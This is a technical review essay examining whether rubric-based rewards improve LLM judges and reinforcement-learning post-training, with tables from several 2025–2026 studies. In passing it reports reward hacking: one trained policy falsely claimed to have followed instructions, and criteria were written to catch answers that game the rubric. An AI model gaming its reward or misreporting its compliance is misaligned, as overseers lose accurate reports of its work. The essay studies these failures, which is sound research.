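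*Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features that a program derives from data, which add no new information but can make existing information easier to use. A synthetic rubric could work this way. A model may know that correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous but fail to consider this when it rates an answer in one pass. If it first writes down what a good answer should contain, that fact is in its context when it grades. A judge that reasons at length before answering may already make such a list, in which case a written rubric should help it less.

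The reply is sound, but it shows only that writing criteria first can help. Usable information is never negative in this theory because every predictor is allowed to ignore its input. A judge told to grade by a rubric is not free to ignore it, so a poor rubric can make the judge grade worse than it would without one.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows that splitting a judgment into parts can raise or lower accuracy. Every judge saw the same question, answer and trusted reference in a single call, and decided whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time when it applied a general rubric as a whole. It was right 57% of the time when it split the answer into claims and checked each one, and 93% when it split the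 reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer.

An answer that leaves out half the content can pass every check on the claims it does make. Splitting the reference exposes the omissions but uses about 28% more text than the general rubric. Zhang built the incomplete answers by cutting the reference content in half, a test that suits splitting the reference unusually well. On a small hand-labeled set with a looser standard, splitting the answer did better than the general rubric. Still, the choice between splitting the answer and splitting the reference changed accuracy by tens of points, though the judge was given the same information, which the no-new-information argument would not lead us to expect.

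### Naive and refined rubrics

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on synthetic rubrics in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a study from Meta. They used two benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. They took 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming from JudgeBench, and about 10,200 human preferences from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which come from a public chatbot comparison site. The same model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the rubrics and judged the answers.

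| How the judge worked | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Rubric written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive decomposition with filtering | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Using a rubric written from the prompt alone, which is the case the no-new-information argument describes, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by about 13 points, to below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ties may be part of the reason, because the paper's judge prefers an answer only if its score is strictly higher, and generic criteria that both answers meet produce no preference.

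The method that did best, recursive rubric decomposition, builds the list in stages:

1. A model drafts criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones, since an item that most answers satisfy cannot tell them apart.
3. The system discards criteria that favor answers from the small model Llama 3 8B over those from GPT-4o, and criteria that overlap with others.
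4. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.
5. A final step sets the weights so that criteria whose verdicts tend to move together count for less.

Shen and colleagues justify the design with a bound on the chance that the judge picks the wrong answer. Let μ be the average amount by which a criterion's verdict leans toward the better answer. With equal weights and equal correlations, the bound is

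chance of error ≤ exp(−μ²/(2v))

where v is the variance of the mean derived above, s²(p + (1 − p)/K). Splitting criteria raises K, removing redundant ones lowers p, and the filter for weaker-model answers tries to keep μ positive. If the criteria on average favor the worse answer, the bound no longer applies and a longer rubric makes things worse.

It is harder to say how much of the 17.7-point gain over the plain judge comes from better measurement. When GPT-4o saw only its own sample answers, without Gemini's, the best version reached 62.3% on JudgeBench. A version with equal weights reached 57.4%, which is 1.8 points above no rubric, or about six of the 350 pairs. Most of the improvement therefore depended on reading answers from a second strong model, and when a question had a right answer, those samples may have contained it. The filter also relied on the developers' knowledge that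 GPT-4o is better than Llama 3 8B. The comparison did not include a plain judge with as many calls as the rubric judge, which answered around 20 questions about each answer.

Fu and colleagues come closer to a test without an outside source, because in their benchmark runs one model wrote the sample answer, the criteria and the verdicts. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 56.5% with a single-pass rubric to 74.8% with criteria from five points of view. This gain supports the idea that a model can know more than it uses in one attempt. But they compared only rubric-based methods, so their results don't show whether the better rubric beats using no rubric.

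Shen and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 real user prompts, with a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. GPT-4o wrote the criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B judged responses against them. On BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks, Qwen scored 77.9% before training, 78.5% after training on direct preference judgments, 79.2% with ordinary rubrics and 82.8% with the refined rubrics. The corresponding scores for Llama were 67.0%, 66.3%, 66.9% and 71.1%.

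Ordinary synthetic rubrics were thus hardly better than the plain judge as a reward, and refined ones gained four or five points. On the difficult portion of HealthBench, the refined rubrics raised the Qwen model's scores by 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. Both benchmarks grade against criteria, so they may favor a policy trained to satisfy criteria. During training, the reward rose by about 150% with refined rubrics and by 10 to 20% with the others, but each method's reward came from its own rubrics, so these percentages are weak evidence of which policy was better.

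### How much depends on the judge

Judging one criterion at a time did not by itself make small models reliable judges in a study by Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026). *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on single criteria, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. On science questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a macro-F1 of only 0.44 when it wrote out its verdicts, and the largest model reached only 0.61. Macro-F1 weighs met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 1.

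The researchers then left the 1.7-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations. The score rose to 0.84. The model evidently represented much of what it needed to decide whether an answer met a criterion, but did not express it in words. The probe made this information usable, although it had some outside instruction, since it was trained on GPT-4o labels for about 1,000 questions.

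As the reward for GRPO, the probe raised a policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. Both judged criterion by criterion, so the difference in scores came from how well each applied the same standard.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a fixed set of medical and science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues, using five different judges. On HealthBench, the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The difference between the best and worst judges was therefore about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, the trained policies scored between 0.345 and 0.406.

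A rubric of easily checked facts should give similar results with any competent judge. The results instead varied by judge, which is evidence against the claim that most of the benefit comes from writing down the criteria. But the experiment used implicit aggregation, so it doesn't show whether judging each criterion separately would reduce the variation. The choice of judge also affected how long the answers became. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of answers on a HealthBench sample reached a cap of 4,000 characters, against about 4% for the untrained model.

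Simply averaging the judges' scores did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 on their own produced policies that scored 0.296 and 0.338 on HealthBench, and their average produced one that scored 0.307. Two changes improved the results. The first gave more weight to a judge whose probabilities were concentrated on one rating. The second assigned an answer its group's average reward when two judges differed by more than 30% of the scale, so that the policy learned nothing from it under GRPO. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as the judges, this method reached 0.364 on HealthBench and, with a looser threshold for disagreement, 0.412 on GPQA.

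The gain on GPQA over the best single judge, 0.412 against 0.406, was not statistically significant. The HealthBench result is better supported but probably overstated, because the team chose the 30% threshold using a sample of the same HealthBench prompts. On that sample, thresholds of 25% and 35% both gave lower scores than no threshold, which suggests that the method is sensitive to the exact threshold or that the measurements are noisy.

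Averaging judges disappoints because their errors are correlated. By the variance formula, K verdicts with error correlation p are worth K/(1 + (K − 1)p) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured p for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and each item had 100 human labels. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

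These are correlations between different models answering the same question, whereas a rubric's variance depends on correlations between one model's answers to different questions, so 0.39 is not an estimate of p for a rubric. Still, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually more accurate, and when they come from the same developer. Adding a better judge to a panel may therefore introduce fewer new mistakes but also catch fewer of the existing ones.

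## The reply that rubrics bring in knowledge the judge lacks

The second defense of rubric rewards builds on the exceptions to the no-new-information argument, where something from outside the models enters the reward. A defender can say that a rubric carries this outside knowledge to the judge, and that its worth depends on who supplies the knowledge. Published systems draw it from five main sources.

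| Source | What it adds | How it reaches the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | What a competent person would look for in an answer to this question | They write the criteria |
| A reference answer | One answer that the developer trusts | A model turns it into criteria |
| A document | Facts that the models may never have learned | A model draws criteria from it, and the judge may read it too |
| Preference labels | Which of two answers a rater chose | Training favors rubrics that lead the judge to the rater's choice |
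| A program | Whether an answer meets a computable requirement | Its output settles the verdict |

Only the program supplies ground truth in the strict sense. The other sources are as good as the experts, documents and raters behind them.

### Human and synthetic rubrics compared

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2025 study from Scale AI, compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by a model for the same prompts. The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of prompts, a generalist set and an expert set of problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. People wrote a rubric for every prompt, averaging 10 criteria in the generalist set and 18 in the expert set.

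In one expert prompt, the task is to find an economical way to make the compound 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane from glyoxal. The rubric awards 5 points for a valid step that forms a six-membered ring and names two reactions that would work. It deducts 10 points if the answer proposes a geometrically impossible molecule, and it includes an example of one. With this rubric, a judge that would otherwise have missed the impossible molecule can look for it.

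The team also had o3-mini write rubrics for the same prompts and, in a separate run, used o3-mini as a Likert judge. The table includes several extensions of the human rubric. "Score" is the share of points earned on held-out human rubrics. "Win rate" is how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, regardless of which came first.

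| Reward during training | Generalist score | Generalist win rate | Expert score | Expert win rate | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 39.0 | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 58.8 | 51.3 | 36.7 | 44.0 | 34.5 |
| Synthetic rubric | 58.8 | 52.8 | 37.1 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Human rubric | 61.0 | 62.2 | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric + fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 53.3 | 36.6 |
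| Human rubric + criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 64.9 | 40.9 | 57.1 | 33.6 |
| Human rubric + criteria from pairs (original model as comparison) | 62.7 | 67.6 | 41.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Human rubric + criteria from pairs (previous training step as comparison) | 63.2 | 68.2 | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

On generalist prompts, synthetic rubrics did no better than a plain rating. The scores were identical, and the 1.5-point difference in win rate is well within sampling error for 487 test prompts. Human rubrics beat synthetic ones by 2.2 points in score and 9.4 points in win rate. GPT-4.1-mini applied both kinds, so that comparison isolates the effect of who wrote the rubric. The comparison with the plain rating is less controlled because o3-mini gave the ratings.

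The expert results follow the same order, with smaller gaps. Human rubrics led synthetic ones by 2.1 points in score and 5.4 points in win rate. With 332 test prompts, chance could plausibly explain the win-rate gap.

These results support the defender's claim that the rubric's author matters, but they are weaker evidence about correctness. The held-out score uses the same kind of human rubric as the training, so it partly rewards learning what these annotators look for. On AlpacaEval, a public test of chatbot answers, training on human rubrics raised the raw win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but after a correction for answer length the trained model had 28.0% and the untrained one 28.2%. On GPQA Diamond, where the right answers are known, human rubrics did no better than synthetic ones. Human rubrics clearly changed how the policy wrote, but there is little sign here that they made it right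 more often.

The judge also loses some of the knowledge that experts put into the rubrics. The researchers asked people to grade answers against the human-written rubrics, then compared their grades with those of several LLM judges. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.811 on generalist prompts and 0.768 on expert ones, whose rubrics contain the most specialized knowledge.

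### New criteria from pairs of answers

A rubric written in advance cannot anticipate every flaw that appears during training. OnlineRubrics, the method that the Scale AI study introduces, adds criteria as training goes on:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight answers, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
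2. o3-mini reads one answer from each side together with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and looks for signs that an answer is gaming the rubric.
3. It turns those differences into weighted criteria. Its instructions forbid it to use its own knowledge, so each criterion must rest on something in one of the two answers.
4. After eight comparisons, the model merges the duplicates. About eight new criteria remain and join the human rubric for that step.

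The formal motivation assumes that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The error in the training update is then bounded:

size of the error ≤ G × M

Here M is the total weight of the missing criteria, and G measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. The proof does not show that o3-mini will find the criteria that matter.

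The new criteria raised the generalist win rate from 62.2% to 68.2% at best, and the expert win rate from 51.8% to 61.0%. Neither gain came from outside knowledge, since a model wrote the criteria by comparing the answers of other models. The gains fit better with the first reply, that a judge can know more than it uses. Comparing answers may bring out what an overall rating misses.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object that criteria drawn from sample answers can miss a requirement that every sample meets or every sample fails. If all sixteen answers to the sodium bicarbonate question recommended 780 mEq in the first four hours, comparing them would not produce a criterion about the dose.

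### Documents that the policy never sees

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory started from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents in a US government archive. GPT-OSS-120B read the documents and wrote questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question. The judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, saw the question, the answer, the passage and the rubric, and could give partial credit on each criterion.

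On held-out questions, the original model earned 26.1% of the available points. A version trained to imitate answers from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the GRPO policy earned 71.7%. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, and on the larger GPQA Main set from 25.2% to 33.9%. Both are multiple-choice tests with four options, so the original model did no better than guessing. Gains on two mathematics tests were under three points.

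The GPQA results are useful because they don't depend on the training judge, but they come from a single run. The in-domain score is harder to interpret because GPT-OSS-20B graded both training and testing. The trained 8-billion-parameter policy scored close to GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that wrote the rubrics, but it may have learned how such rubrics award points as well as some science.

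The experiment also can't show whether the passage or the rubric produced the result, because the passage entered the reward through both the criteria and the judge's prompt. Two more runs would separate their effects. In one, the judge would read the passage and give a single overall rating. In the other, the judge would apply a rubric written without the passage. Bhattarai and colleagues compared their policy only with the original model and the imitation-trained version, and acknowledge that they did not isolate each component.

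A rubric can also give a judge information it cannot perceive. *AutoRubric* (2025), a training method for questions about images (not the grading framework of nearly the same name), lists reasoning steps that a sound solution should contain. A judge can then check the policy's written reasoning against the list without interpreting the image.

### Criteria that a program can check

Language models often misjudge requirements such as word limits when they only read the text. Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, gives the judge a Python interpreter, so that it can write and run a short program to count words or look for forbidden terms. A separate model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, without seeing any answers. It labels each criterion as a hard rule, which an answer meets or fails, or as a principle, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. With m principles scoring p₁ to pₘ, the reward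 is

reward = number of hard rules met + (p₁ + … + pₘ) / (101 × m)

The second term is always less than 1, so principles can change the order only of answers that meet the same number of hard rules. In the sodium bicarbonate example, if the correct dose were the only hard rule, answer C would rank last instead of ahead of B.

ReVeR's two models, with 4 billion parameters each, picked the preferred answer more often on average than 8-billion-parameter rubric judges that compare answers side by side. Their lead was clearest on instruction following, where countable requirements are common.

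A program that counts words, however, adds no fact that a careful judge could not have worked out from the answer itself. This kind of check supports the first reply, about judging error, at least as much as the second. A program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs it against prepared test cases does add new information.

### Preference labels

Preference labels can also train the rubric writer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, Rubric-ARM, built from two copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy writes a rubric from the prompt, and the other reads the rubric and two answers and picks the one it judges better. Both copies receive a reward when the choice matches the label. Training alternates between the copies, updating one while the other stays fixed.

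Some of the labels are ordinary AI feedback, because the public collections behind the training data include UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4.

The table gives average accuracy across ten sets of paired answers. RM-R1 is a family of judges that also learned from preference labels but reason without a separate rubric.

| Judge | Uses a rubric | Learned from labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
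| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No | No | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rubric by GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | No | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | Yes | No | 58.9% |
| RM-R1, 7B | No | Yes | 61.7% |
| RM-R1, 32B | No | Yes | 74.0% |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | Yes | By imitating synthetic rubrics and judgments | 70.1% |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | Yes | Yes | 74.8% |

After training, the rubric judge scored 16 points higher than the same model with prompting alone. Xu and colleagues also rewarded the judge for addressing every criterion, and accuracy fell to 72.6% without that reward. With Rubric-ARM as the GRPO reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on instruction-following and chat benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 was the reward.

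This favors rubrics, but the competing judges differ from Rubric-ARM's in more than the rubric. The 7B RM-R1 judge started from an older Qwen model, and the 32B version, four times the size of Rubric-ARM's judge, nearly matched it. The comparison lacks a Qwen3-8B judge trained on the same labels without a rubric. The Gemini rows give a cleaner comparison, though they involve no labels. The rubric raised Gemini's accuracy from 13.2% to 42.5% on a set of strict formatting instructions but lowered it from 89.6% to 79.6% on ordinary chat.

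Liu and Wang, who also worked on Rubric-ARM, trained ReVeR's rubric writer on preference labels and found that its rubrics led to more accurate choices but agreed less with expert rubrics. A rubric writer can evidently learn criteria that predict the label without stating what a good answer requires. Higher accuracy did not always help the policy either. The most accurate side-by-side rubric judge in their GRPO comparison produced a policy that claimed to have followed instructions and did worse than the untrained model on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check.

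### Expert writing as the standard

In Meta's work on AI-written prose, the same format gave opposite verdicts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which trains a writer on rubrics aligned with human experts. The figures below are from Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article on the study that Meta published in September.

The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. An LLM judge then compared it with the original. With Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges, the judges preferred the AI text in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The preference grew stronger when GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, and the AI text then scored higher every time. According to Meta, those rubrics tended to mark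 human authors down for deliberate omissions and reward breadth and fluency.

The team then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages scored higher. They used 52 sections from 13 papers and held out five of the papers for validation. Over seven rounds, the experts' passages from the held-out papers went from trailing by an average of 4.2 to leading by 2.76. The verdict changed because the team knew which passages the experts had written.

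This assumes the published passage is better. A rubric could meet that target by rewarding signs of human authorship that have little to do with quality, although the reversal also held for papers the team had not used for revision.

Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the revised rubrics. The trained model scored 9.60 on the least favorable of three learned rubrics for paper sections, on a scale that sets human writing at 10. The human evidence is 38 blind judgments. Researchers preferred the trained model's sections for their own papers to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18, and readers preferred its short stories 19 times out of 20. These results suggest that training helped, but they don't test whether aligned rubrics beat ordinary ones, because the judges only compared the trained model with the untrained one. On Wikipedia articles, the trained model scored only 4.0 out of 10, up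 from 2.7, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues had an AI agent build a benchmark, including its grading criteria. They counted a benchmark as better if AI models scored lower on it and it passed a set of quality checks. When a person gave the agent one sentence of direction for a benchmark on replies to peer reviewers, the agent's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 84.4 out of 100 on the result. When the agent instead got a detailed specification and a selected list of sources, the model scored 43.5. Each figure comes from one run with ten tasks, but the gap is large. Lee and colleagues found that generic detail barely helped an AI labeler, and this result suggests that specific detail from a person can help a great deal.

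### Training on a rubric without a judge

If the value of a rubric lies in its contents, a policy should be able to learn from it without a judge. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. They first gave four Qwen models each question with its rubric, and the models' rubric scores rose by 43 to 46 points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science. Part of that rise is unsurprising, since the prompt contained the grading criteria.

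Their training method uses the same effect. The policy writes one answer from the question alone. A frozen copy of the original model, with the rubric in its prompt, then computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in that answer. Training moves the policy's probabilities toward those of the copy. The rubric therefore affects the training signal at every token, while GRPO reduces it to one number per answer.

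Across the four models, self-distillation improved rubric scores by an average of 6.1 points on two medical tests, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On two science tests, the gains were 4.9 points for self-distillation and 4.5 for GRPO. Most of these results come from single runs, and the differences are small enough to count as a tie. Self-distillation needed no judge calls, while GRPO needed about a million for the medical data alone.

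The tie suggests that much of the signal is in the text of the rubric, and that a judge's verdicts are only one way to get it into the policy. It also weakens the idea that rubric training works mainly because judging one criterion at a time is more accurate, since nobody judged anything here. A skeptic can correctly call the rubric a longer prompt, but that is a weak criticism because the prompt raised the same model's score by at least 31 points.

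The judge still mattered in some runs. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO beat self-distillation on science by 39.2 to 35.9 and tied with it on medicine. The judge also did some harm. A language model that checked medical claims rated 30.5% of them false before training, 45.1% after GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 35.1% after self-distillation. These rubrics were synthetic, so the experiment shows that a rubric can transmit knowledge but not that the knowledge came from people.

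In medicine, the policy kept only about a fifth of the improvement from seeing the rubric when it answered new questions without one. In science, it kept about a ninth. Each question has its own rubric, so the policy probably carries over general habits, such as covering risks, more than particular facts.

### Whether the rubric deserves the credit

A skeptic can accept that outside knowledge helps without crediting the rubric. A Likert judge could read the source document, and a reference-guided judge could read the trusted answer. Preference labels could train an ordinary reward model, and a program's result could be added to an overall rating. If those rewards worked as well as rubric rewards, the list of criteria would only be another way to supply the knowledge.

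Few experiments with outside sources include the runs that would test this. Bhattarai and colleagues did not test a Likert judge that was given the passage, and Rubric-ARM had no matched judge without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues report that rubric rewards matched or beat judges that were given a reference answer, which is modest evidence for rubrics. In the self-distillation study, showing the frozen copy a reference answer instead of the rubric lowered the peak medical score from 36.8 to 34.0 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and from 27.4 to 25.3 for the 3-billion-parameter one. But the same original model wrote those references with access to the rubric, so an expert's answer might have done better.

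Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a reference answer is only one way to satisfy a rubric and may leave out some of its criteria. Without the chemistry rubric, a judge with a reference answer would see one route to the compound and have to guess whether another route was acceptable and which mistakes were fatal. An expert could attach a note listing the alternatives and the fatal mistakes, but that note would be a rubric, so the skeptic and the defender partly disagree about the word "rubric".

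Defenders can also say that people can read, edit and audit a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues criticize preference-based training for its opaque rewards. In the OnlineRubrics paper, the added criteria listed beneath the glyoxal question are mistakenly about protecting human neurons. Whether the mistake is in the figure or in the training data, a reader can spot it in seconds, but could not see the same confusion inside a reward model. Meta's researchers could also see that their first rubrics penalized deliberate omissions, and they rewrote the instructions.

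People can read and audit a rubric, but this is mainly an advantage over reward models, since they can read a reference answer too. Reading a rubric also doesn't show whether the judge applied it correctly, and ReVeR's label-trained rubrics show that readable criteria can drift away from what experts would ask for. Scale is the larger obstacle to auditing. Bhattarai and colleagues' 100,000 questions came with at least half a million criteria, and the automatic checks they describe covered form, such as whether every field was present and no weight was negative. Anyone could audit one of those rubrics, but people are unlikely to read more than a small sample.

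## Training comparisons of rubric scores and single overall scores

The most direct test of whether a rubric adds anything is to train the same policy twice with the same judge, once with a rubric in the judge's prompt and once with a prompt that asks only for an overall score. Four studies come close to this design. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al.) is the best known and has the most follow-up experiments.

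### The two tests

Gunjal and colleagues trained one set of policies on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench. They trained another set on science questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond.

The physicians' criteria in HealthBench carry positive points for things a good answer does and negative points for mistakes. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score is then

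score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth +10, +5 and −8. An answer that does both good things but also makes the mistake scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 15 = 0.47, and an empty answer scores 0. Some researchers instead give points for avoiding each mistake, which raises the available points to 23, the flawed answer's score to 15/23 = 0.65, and the empty answer's score to 8/23 = 0.35. Studies also use different judges, so HealthBench scores are safe to compare only within one study.

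GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions. A program extracts the letter the policy chose, and GPT-4o does so only when the program can't find it. A policy therefore can't raise its score by writing in a way that a judge likes. But the test doesn't measure the quality of the policy's explanations, which are much of what the rubrics grade.

### The main experiment in medicine and science

The runs differed only in the reward. Each started from Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The team had about 20,000 prompts in each subject. The table gives the HealthBench scores from the first version of the paper, a July 2025 preprint.

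| Reward | What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Likert judge | Nothing | 0.249 |
| Reference-guided judge | A trusted answer | 0.316 |
| Generic rubric | Four criteria, the same for every question | 0.247 |
| Explicit aggregation | The question's own rubric, one criterion at a time | 0.256 to 0.298 |
| Implicit aggregation | The question's own rubric, all at once | 0.311 to 0.319 |

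Gunjal and colleagues revised the paper that October and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The published version shows the main results in a chart and gives the gains as percentages. The best rubric reward beat the Likert judge by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, whereas the preprint's HealthBench figures work out to a gain of about 28%. In the published version, Gunjal and colleagues also claim "small but consistent gains" over the reference-guided judge, but in the preprint that judge's score of 0.316 falls inside the range for implicit aggregation.

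Much of this supports the skeptical view that rubric rewards are AI feedback with a longer prompt. Implicit aggregation, which is literally a longer prompt, did best. If the gain came mainly from judging one criterion at a time, explicit aggregation should have won. The fixed weights may explain why it didn't, but the format that defenders of rubrics favor still came second.

The comparison with the reference-guided judge weakens the case for rubrics even more. Both kinds of judge drew on the same outside source, since the rubrics came from the reference answers. In the preprint, giving the judge a reference answer added 0.067, and replacing the answer with a rubric added at most another 0.003. Wolfe also sees only marginal gains over the reference-guided judge in the published results.

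The generic rubric did no better than no rubric. Its four criteria are correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness, which a competent judge would consider anyway. Lee and colleagues found much the same when they gave an AI labeler more general instructions. Some of the failure may come from the scoring, which used explicit aggregation with equal weights. Still, the generic rubric made the prompt longer without helping. If the skeptic is right that a rubric is only a prompt, the useful part of that prompt is the part specific to the question.

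### Rubrics written without a reference answer

A second experiment is more relevant to the dispute. The team set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others, which already had physicians' rubrics. This let them compare human rubrics with synthetic ones, and synthetic rubrics written with and without a reference answer. All the rubric rewards in this table used implicit aggregation.

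| Training method | HealthBench, 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Likert judge | 23.9% |
| Reference-guided judge | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with a rubric that a model wrote from the question alone led to a score 8.1 points higher than training with the Likert judge, and did as well as training with a judge that was shown a trusted answer. This is the paper's strongest result for defenders of rubric rewards, because the reward used no outside knowledge about the particular question.

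The team's comparison of rubric writers, none of which was given a reference answer, counts against explaining the result as distillation from a better rubric writer.

| Model that wrote the rubrics | HealthBench, 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 31.1% |

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so in its row the same model wrote the rubrics and applied them. The no-new-information argument applies to this case, yet the score is 8.8 points above the Likert result. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which almost certainly has less medical knowledge than GPT-4o-mini, wrote rubrics that worked nearly as well. Distillation can't explain why a weaker model's rubrics improve a stronger judge. The better explanation is that the judge had knowledge it wasn't using, and the rubrics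 led it to use more of it.

The Likert judge, however, had to start its response with the rating, so it could not reason before scoring. The judge with a rubric had the same restriction, but the rubric in its prompt already supplied part of the reasoning. Wolfe notes that developers usually ask a judge to write an explanation before it scores, and that this makes the scores more accurate. A fairer baseline would let the judge write down what a good answer needs and then rate the answer. Gunjal and colleagues did not include one, so the 8-point gain may partly reflect the benefit of reasoning before scoring. They also left out the other control that a fair comparison needs, an average of repeated ratings.

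The instructions to the rubric writer may also have helped. They suggest qualities to cover, including completeness, empathy, contextual relevance and patient-centeredness. HealthBench grades similar qualities, with separate scores for completeness, communication and awareness of context. The Likert prompt mentions none of these qualities. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the generic rubric in the main experiment also named general qualities, and that didn't help.

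The evidence that the rubric's formal structure helps is weaker. Using only the Essential criteria gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Dropping the Pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good pitfalls are hard for a model to write because it has to anticipate how another model will fail. Dropping the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, so telling the judge how much each criterion mattered did not help here.

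### Judges of different sizes

Gunjal and colleagues also claim that rubrics help smaller judges most. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with four judges, each with and without a rubric, and reported the results on synthetic medical data.

| Judge | Overall score only | With the rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
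| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |

The smallest judge gained the most, but gains did not fall steadily as judge size increased. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, and GPT-4o-mini, which gave the best results with a rubric, gained more than either of the middle two. The paper also describes the scores with rubrics as more tightly clustered, but they span 2.9 points, only slightly less than the 3.4 points without rubrics.

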